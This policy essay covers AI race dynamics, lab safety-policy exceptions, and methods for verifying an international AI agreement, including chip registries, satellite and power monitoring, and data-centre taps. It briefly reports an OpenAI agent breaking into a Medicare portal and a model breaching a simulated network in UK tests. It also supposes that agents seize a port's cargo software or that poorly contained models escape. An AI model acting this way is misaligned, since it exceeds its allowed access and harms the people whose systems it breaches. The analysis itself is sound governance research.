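Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue without a formal model that racing would be a mistake even for a selfish state. The state could lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the AI it had built. A race could lead to war because it would hasten the automation of military decisions and make each side fear a sudden shift in power. Rendall and colleagues assume that superintelligence is possible and that unsafe development is faster than safe development. In the terms of the worked example, they think *L* is very large.

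Officials might race to build frontier AI even if they knew the danger. During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be dead than Red, and a government that felt the same way about its rival's AI might accept a substantial risk of losing control of AI. Evidence about that risk would not sway such a government much, because it would consider defeat as bad as losing control.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that both countries are racing. China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has at times loosened its controls on chip exports to China. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies are pursuing the most capable models, while China wants the world to adopt its cheaper open ones. If that is right, the United States would lose less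 by holding back than supporters of speed fear. However, a secret Chinese project would leave few public signs, and American talk of a race could push Beijing to join one.

Official statements show that the race argument influences the debate, at least in Washington, where Trump uses it against regulation. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also wanted Washington to keep its chip controls to slow China's progress. ABC News quotes China's foreign ministry as replying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In their statements, neither government offers to slow down if the other does.

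That still doesn't prove either would refuse such an offer. Trump also opposes international regulation on sovereignty grounds, so he might reject limits on AI even if China had no AI industry. Beijing was responding to a proposal designed to hold China back, and it might respond differently to equal limits.

### Exceptions in company safety policies

Fudenberg and Koh recall Amodei saying at Davos in January 2026 that he would prefer every developer to slow down, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Some companies account for this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep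 its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

Anthropic reserved a similar option in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 state conditions for halting a model's deployment. Such a promise is weaker if the company can change the conditions when a rival ignores them. The usual defence of such changes is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. This is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon can already use the rival's model. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each additional poorly contained model could also escape.

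The exceptions show that companies expect competitive pressure and want freedom to respond to it. They don't show that any company has used one, and a company could also weaken its safeguards without invoking an exception. A national law could forbid such exceptions for every developer it covers, but a company concerned about a foreign rival would then ask its government for relief from the law.

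### What happened when governments regulated

Companies have sometimes kept products out of a market because of its rules. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's data protection authority issued an order against it, and brought it back with new privacy notices and age checks. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU because the rules there were unpredictable.

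In these cases the companies withheld a service or threatened to, but did not move a laboratory. The disputes involving Italy and Meta also mainly concerned personal data. The cases show that regulation can delay Europeans' access to products, which is a real drawback, but they provide little evidence about whether developers would leave to avoid strict safety rules.

Competition has had a clearer effect on legislators. The French developer Mistral lobbied to relax rules on general-purpose models, arguing that they would hinder European companies. The European Commission later presented its Digital Omnibus partly as a way to make European business more competitive. This looks like the pressure the race argument predicts, but the Omnibus postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI and left the duties for the most capable models in force.

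Europe's weak position in frontier AI is poor evidence that regulation makes a country fall behind, because Europe already trailed the United States and China before the AI Act's duties for frontier models began. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager say it would be incorrect to blame the gap on the European model of governance, though they think national standards could make it harder for European companies to catch up.

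China offers a better test because some AI services there must pass security assessments before launch, and American federal law has no equivalent. Chinese models have improved greatly and gained customers among American companies, even though US export controls deny Chinese developers the most advanced chips. The assessments evidently did not prevent this, although the developers might have advanced faster without them.

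In an older case, biologists in the 1970s voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and agreed on safety measures at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude that the new guidelines helped the research go ahead. But the scientists meant the pause to be temporary, and they broadly agreed on what to do. Frontier AI developers have much larger profits at stake than the biologists did, and their governments expect military advantages.

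Strict rules can even spread abroad. According to *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, companies often find it cheaper to follow European standards everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The same chapter describes US controls on satellite exports that seem to have backfired. After the United States tightened them in the 1990s, its share of the market fell from 73% to 25% in about a decade, while China developed its own technology faster. This example applies more to export controls, which directly cost a country sales, than to safety rules.

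None of these rules made a country's own frontier developers stop training while foreign rivals continued, which is the case where the race argument predicts the most trouble. It is also impossible to count the laws that ministers never proposed because they feared falling behind other countries. If Congress adopted the waiting period Amodei has suggested between much stronger models, the effect on American companies' lead would provide the first direct evidence.

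## Whether compliance with an agreement could be verified

A government has less reason to race if it can confirm that its rival is holding back. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, nobody could check whether China kept a promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

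Sacks had sounded more confident about hardware. In 2025 PC Gamer quoted him as saying that AI chips come in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons, and that it is "very easy" to verify that they are where they should be. The two statements are compatible, because an inspector can find a rack without knowing what it is computing.

Researchers who work on verification also start with computing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms: large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to the chips, and operations can be counted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways.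 Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices needed.

Nuclear verification was also less straightforward than Sacks suggests. Technology sometimes limited it, but according to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), the main obstacles were domestic and international politics.

### What there is to check

Governments might promise to keep training runs below a limit, test models before release, report serious incidents, or protect model files from theft. To check a training limit, an inspector has to measure a physical quantity. Checking a promise about testing requires knowing whether the test took place, whether the developer submitted the right model, and whether the test was adequate. For incident reports, the inspector has to find out whether a company left anything out. A security audit has to judge whether an attempted theft would fail, possibly before anyone has tried.

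Baker and colleagues separate two tasks in verifying promises about computing. Inspectors must confirm that owners have accurately declared how they use their chips, and that there are no undeclared uses. Methods that work well inside a known data centre may not help inspectors find a secret one.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each advanced AI chip's owner and location from the factory until the chip is destroyed. A registry is practical because very few companies can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gives a speculative estimate that about three factories produce all the processors, so inspectors could track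 everything that leaves them.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A registry wouldn't find those, but it would make it much harder to add to them.

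Registering chips reveals how much hardware an owner has but nothing about its models. Ansari thinks a registry needs some engineering but no fundamental research. Governments can already study customs records for signs that chips are passing through intermediaries.

Inspectors could also test whether a registered chip is where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

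The location check works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider key extraction the main security problem. American exporters may soon need such a check. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

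### Satellites and electricity records

A government can photograph another country's data centres from space without asking permission. Large ones are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is far too big for an ordinary building of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units of a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

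Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws a lot of power, day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices and shops. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, so investigators looking for smaller sites would have far too many to check. They also need the utility's cooperation, and they can't tell from the amount of power whether the chips are training a language model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training would raise a false alarm.

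These methods are ready now and expose few secrets, but they work best on large sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could conceal a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively tried, although they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that their threshold of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

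### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the registry and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, including for having the host's staff accompany inspectors everywhere.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. To find out, inspectors would need to examine the workloads, which could expose model weights, code and customers' data. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of assurance, the highest of which includes inspections at short notice, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspections are also labour-intensive, and the chips go unmonitored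 between visits unless inspectors leave monitoring equipment in place.

A much cruder solution is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because the owner would lose the income from running existing models. But the inspectors would learn almost nothing about those models and would need no new technology.

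### Devices in and around the chips

Many researchers hope that devices could confirm what chips are doing without revealing the data. One approach is to meter operations on the chip. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them to mislead an inspector. Nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they began now, meters would become common in data centres between about 2032 and 2034.

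Another possibility is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip runs code that the chip's owner cannot observe or alter. Two governments could agree on a test, run it on a model there, and receive only the result. Some chips already have this feature, but according to Ansari, existing versions do not support work spread over several AI chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

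Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, because technicians can add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. An auditor keeps the fingerprints and can later demand some of the original data, which go to a secure facility for checking. The auditor uses the fingerprints to check that the owner has handed over the original data. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

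Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they get roughly the same result. They would need a computing cluster that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A less intrusive method is to classify computing work by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when system owners were not trying to fool them. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate attempts to evade them.

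Some designs would also let an outside authority disable a chip. Many governments would refuse to run their economies on chips that a rival could turn off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. Keeping measurement separate from the power to disable chips seems simpler, at least for a first agreement.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Dario Amodei favors placing some outside evaluators inside American laboratories. Someone working on site can notice things that satellites and meters can't detect, such as whether staff followed up a warning or whether the monitors were on during an internal test. They were off during a test at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and a resident evaluator might have asked why. Governments could arrange this at home quite soon, and Britain's AISI already tests models by agreement with developers. But resident evaluators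 learn a great deal about a company, so it is hard to imagine the United States and China admitting each other's.

Rivals would therefore need to check test results from a distance. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the evaluators have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the test effective. Confidential computing could eventually help with the first two, but it cannot improve a bad test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can validate nuclear measurements against objective standards, but have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

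Using whistleblowers to verify compliance requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors, and having them meet inspectors regularly so that they can report anything false. Inspectors would ask only about compliance, to protect other secrets.

Public lists of contributors include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people but only 18% with 20. In reality, people's decisions to report are not independent, and a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison. Such a project will also need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the engineering.

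Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Smaller countries would have to decide whether to believe what the agencies told them.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone, because inspections can make them less safe. An inspector who can find forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the permitted ones, so states often refuse inspections. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

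In their model, an agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would deter cheating without giving the monitoring state so great a military advantage that it would prefer to attack or arm. Detection never has to be perfect. If monitoring revealed cheating but nothing else of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state gains 4 from cheating if it is undetected and loses 12 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *d*, the state can expect 4(1 − *d*) − 12*d* from cheating. This reaches zero when *d* is 25%, so monitoring has to detect at least a quarter of violations to remove the expected gain. The agreement is worth 3 to the state before it subtracts the harm from exposing its secrets.

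| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counting | 30% | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Full inspection | 60% | 5 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

Full inspection and chip counting both deter cheating, but the state would reject full inspection because it would be better off with no agreement than with one that required it. The state would accept chip counting, although this method misses 70% of violations.

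If the gain from cheating rises to 12, perhaps because the government expects a secret project to bring it decisive military power, monitoring must detect half of all violations. Chip counting detects too few and full inspection still reveals too much, so no agreement is possible. A device that detected 55% of violations with a secrecy loss of 2 would make one possible again. This is the best argument for taps and sealed chips, which could give inspectors more information about compliance and less about everything else.

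Deterrence depends on the penalty as much as on the detection rate. If the gain from cheating is 4 but other governments would respond so weakly that the penalty is only 4, the required detection rate doubles to 50%. Better sensors can partly make up for a weak penalty, but they will not deter a state that expects no penalty at all.

Coe and Vaynman found the tradeoff in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

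The nuclear test ban followed the same pattern. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and the Soviet Union would accept three. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but did not ban underground tests.

Compliance with an AI agreement would be easy to verify in some respects and hard in others. A frontier data centre is conspicuous, but permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips, which may also hold trade secrets or military data. Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff between verification and secrecy to be severe under these conditions. They contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are much harder to distinguish from civilian products. Rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on counting chips than on examining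 software.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on training

Whether counting chips is enough depends on how many chips a violation requires. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations but lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24. Training at lower precision would cut this to about two years.

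Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27. At the same speed per chip, clusters of different sizes would reach these limits in roughly the following times:

| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days |
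| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, so outside observation gives fairly good assurance of compliance with a training limit of 10^27 FLOP. It gives almost no assurance for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a site too small for satellites to find could reach that in a month. To enforce the lower limit, governments would need a registry that accounted for nearly every chip.

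These times assume that algorithms do not improve. But according to Epoch AI research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, which means it falls to roughly a third each year. At that rate, 16 chips that would need five years to train a model with 10^24 operations today could train an equally capable one in 20 months after a year of progress, in about 200 days after two years, and in 67 days after three. Inspectors who counted the chips would not detect this change, because the chips themselves would be the same.

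A limit that stays at 10^24 operations permits better models every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, in three years developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If governments cut the limit to a third each year to compensate, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and the cooling equipment for so few chips would not stand out in satellite images.

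Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden facilities will fail first as training requires less computing. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain effective longer, because inspectors can follow each chip. Spreading training over many sites makes hidden facilities even harder to find. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which makes a chip registry harder to evade.

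### Which promises governments could check

Counting chips does little to verify incident reports. An inspector can compare a report with the company's logs and the victim's records, but has nothing to compare if nobody reports the incident. The victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the break-ins, and Google disclosed its own only after a newspaper asked. A country that reports few incidents may be careful or may be withholding reports. Whistleblowers and outside researchers can uncover some omissions, but nobody can show that a country has reported every incident.

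Auditors can check many security measures today, such as who has access to a model's files. They can also hire specialists to try to break in. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The two highest levels concern attacks by states. Rivals will find it especially hard to verify these two levels together, because a detailed account of how a laboratory protects its files would also help a spy steal them. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so even a perfect audit cannot prove that nobody has already taken a copy.

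A ban on research, which MIRI's treaty includes, may be the hardest commitment to verify. Scher calls its verification one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors could interview researchers and use automated tools to review code at known organisations, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes secret data centres as the most difficult challenge. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator will need computing power but few human colleagues who might reveal the violation. The paper also warns that governments could abuse this kind of monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

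| Promise | Possible now, with access where needed | Needs development | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit training | Find very large data centres; count declared chips | Confirm what chips compute without exposing code; enforce low limits | Rule out every small hidden cluster |
| Test before release | Confirm that a test took place | Prove to a rival that the tested model is the released one | Prove that a model which passes is safe |
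| Report incidents | Compare a report with logs and victims' records | Keep tamper-resistant logs that protect secrets | Prove that no incident is missing |
| Protect model files | Audit safeguards and attempt break-ins | Verify defences against states without weakening them | Prove that nobody has a copy |
| Ban certain research | Interview staff; inspect known organisations | Review code automatically and confidentially | Rule out secret research by a few people or by AI |

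Sacks is right about the last column but wrong about the first. The middle column depends on work that has received little money so far. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant devices, and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up the development of verification technology, although they are not certain that pacing AI would do more good than harm. They argue that without preparation, the government would not have the option of pacing AI.

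Panda also recommends doing the technical work before an agreement seems likely, and the Cold War offers a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites to try out ways of verifying a treaty that their governments had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. The treaty came into force in 1990.

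## What a government needs in order to negotiate and carry out an agreement

Better measuring devices are of little use to a government that has nobody to negotiate over them and no power to act on what they find. Political capacity has seven parts, and outsiders can check for each of them:

1. A mandate from the top: has the leader told particular officials to negotiate, and about what?
2. Agreement among ministries: do the foreign, defence, trade and technology ministries support the same position?
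3. Negotiators who understand the technology: could the delegation explain what a test result means?
4. Independent means of evaluating models: can the government test a model without relying on the developer's word?
5. Legal power over domestic companies: can an official make a developer hand over information or stop what it is doing?
6. A route to ratification: who has to approve an agreement, and by what majority?
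7. Continuity: would the arrangement survive a change of government?

A government can have any of these without wanting an agreement, or want an agreement without having them.

### Mandates and ministries

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a mandate to talk to China about AI. He said in November that the United States had set up the dialogue at President Trump's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But Trump opposes international rules that would restrain the technology, so the mandate probably covers warnings and test methods but not limits on training.

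Both governments have agreed to finish the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, but disagreements within the American administration have slowed it.

Ministries can take a long time to agree even on a voluntary measure at home. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington in April, officials argued over how involved the government should be in testing models before release. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in late May and signed a weaker order in June, as Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order allows at most 30. The delay was partly due to Trump's own reluctance, as he said he had disliked parts of the order and feared it would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

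The AI executive order assigns the design of the reviews to a group that includes the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency and the national standards institute, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). An American negotiator who wanted to offer Beijing a common testing procedure would need all of these agencies to accept it.

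### Negotiators who know the subject

Small island states badly want a climate agreement, since some of them may lose much of their land to the sea. But they have few diplomats, and climate conferences hold many meetings at once, so a delegation of four misses most of them. *Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (Heike Schroeder, Maxwell Boykoff and Laura Spiers, 2012) argued that small delegations put poor countries at a disadvantage. The effect of delegation size is hard to separate from that of money, because countries with large delegations are usually rich and have other ways to get what they want.

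Expertise can partly make up for a shortage of negotiators, but it cannot make larger states want what small states propose. The island states formed an alliance in 1990, pooled their diplomats and took advice from specialist lawyers in London. This expertise helped them submit a serious first draft of a protocol to the UN climate convention in 1994. The draft would have required rich countries to cut their emissions by 20% by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required a cut of only about 5% and gave them until 2012.

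Experts can work quickly when governments give them a narrow question. On 1 July 1958, scientists from eight Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. By 21 August they had agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions of five kilotons or more, with on-site inspections in doubtful cases. President Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations the next day, and they began in October.

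The experts' agreement did not last. They had data from only one underground explosion, and American tests that autumn suggested that such explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they had thought. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side saw it as an attempt to back out of the agreement. The experts had finished their report in seven weeks, but the partial test ban took almost five more years, until 1963, and did not cover underground tests.

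AI negotiators should expect this problem more often, because a test of a model's abilities can become outdated between two rounds of talks. They would need experts who stay for the whole negotiation, not just for a single conference at the beginning, and who have permission to revise what they agreed earlier.

### Britain's access to American models

Few governments can test a frontier model themselves. Iceland signed the Call for Control, but with about 400,000 people it will probably always rely on other countries' results. Britain is much better equipped. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) employs former OpenAI and Google staff and is becoming an example for other countries, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI needs access to other countries' models.

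In April 2024, the UK and US AI institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the United States, from September 2025, said the two countries intended to work closely together and use their expertise in evaluations.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to the company, no organisation outside the United States had access at release. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A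 senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that Washington was again allowing American companies to give AISI early access to their models (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

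Narayan had lobbied for the change but did not promise that it would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The access has continued so far. In late autumn AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the model broke into a simulated company network much sooner than AISI had expected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

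AISI's skills stayed the same through September and October, but its ability to do the work depended on permission from a government that can withdraw it. The University of Surrey has sensibly advised mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. But the documents of 2024 and 2025 were already agreements between public bodies. A useful guarantee would have to be more specific, for instance by specifying how many days Washington could hold back a model and for what reasons.

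### Legal power over companies

The United States has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a speaker in the House of Lords who said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The University of Surrey notes that users in allied countries lost access without warning until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July.

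Washington's power to make a company disclose information is less clear. A letter of 14 May, published by Punchbowl News (2026), asked what policies the country would need if a company refused to share security information or give the government access to a model. In October the White House task force on AI called incident reporting a national security duty. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no description of how the government would monitor compliance or penalise a company that failed to report.

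The British government wants independent experts to be able to check frontier developers, but it lacks the power to ensure this because the companies it most wants to check have their headquarters in the United States. The US government has at least some of that power, but it rejects international oversight.

### Ratification and changes of government

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 are present, so in practice a treaty needs support from both parties. The president decides whether to submit a treaty to the Senate and, once the Senate has approved it, whether to ratify it.

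The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that a government's willingness to ratify a treaty is separate from how easily it can do so. President Clinton signed the treaty and wanted it ratified, but in 1999 only 48 senators voted for it, short of the required two-thirds majority. China signed it on the same day as the United States and has never ratified it either, although its ratification process is much easier. For example, China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after the signing.

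An American president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by making an executive agreement. Some of these agreements rest on the president's own powers, and others on a law that needs only a simple majority in each house of Congress. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline with a memorandum that never went to the Senate. An AI incident channel could be set up the same way. But if a president promised another country inspections of private American data centres, Congress would still have to pass a law giving the inspectors a right of entry.

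Executive agreements are also easier to abandon. President Obama used one to join the Paris climate agreement in 2016. The United States left in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and left again in January 2026. Presidents can also withdraw from treaties that the Senate has approved. The Senate approved the treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later.

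Informal talks can end without any government formally withdrawing, and the Biden administration had no way to bind its successor to continue its AI talks with China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but that it did not seem interested. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that this changed only after Mythos appeared.

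China has had the same leader since 2012, so it did not have this difficulty and could have kept up a long negotiation. But it did not yet much want one on this subject. Four people who attended the 2024 talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

### An alert at night

Suppose Singapore's government tells the US government at 2.40 a.m. on a Sunday, Washington time, that AI agents have taken over the cargo software at its port. The agents seem to be running on an American developer's servers. Someone in Washington has to receive the report, judge whether it is correct, get the developer to act, and reply to Singapore.

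A recent case in Australia shows how receiving an alert can go wrong. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance system, to say that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. But OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so most of the delay came before it sent the email.

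A government would probably use a better address. Since May 2024 the UN has had a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, and Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) counted 116 participating countries by February 2025. Listed contacts may not answer, however. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes "ping" tests, in which the organisation that keeps such a list messages its contacts and times their replies. Governments could easily run one on a Sunday night. In Washington the State Department and the cybersecurity agency both keep staff on duty around the clock, so Singapore's message would probably reach someone.

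That person would then have to find someone who could assess the logs. The activity in them might come from a runaway agent, a criminal using AI tools, or a fault in the port's own software. In Canberra, specialists started checking OpenAI's report on the Monday, four days after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness the next day, although the company had explained it and offered evidence. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. In the United States, the obvious choice to assess such a report is the Commerce Department's AI centre, which already tests models with the main developers. It would need a specialist on call at weekends and a phone number for each developer that someone answers at night, because only the developer can quickly match Singapore's logs with its own.

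If an official calls and the developer sees that its agents are breaking into a port, it may simply stop them. But if the developer disputes that the agents are its own, or says that stopping them would ruin an expensive project, the official would need a way to compel it. An export order like the one in June might cut off millions of customers but leave the developer's internal agents running. Congress could instead let a named official suspend particular agents for, say, 72 hours, with a court reviewing the order afterwards.

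Answering Singapore could take the longest. A reply of "they are ours" may help people sue the developer and may embarrass the government, so lawyers and several departments will want to read it first. The government could authorize the duty officer in advance to acknowledge the alert and pass on technical facts without asking anyone. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose keeping questions of blame out of the channel, which makes it safer to let a junior official reply.

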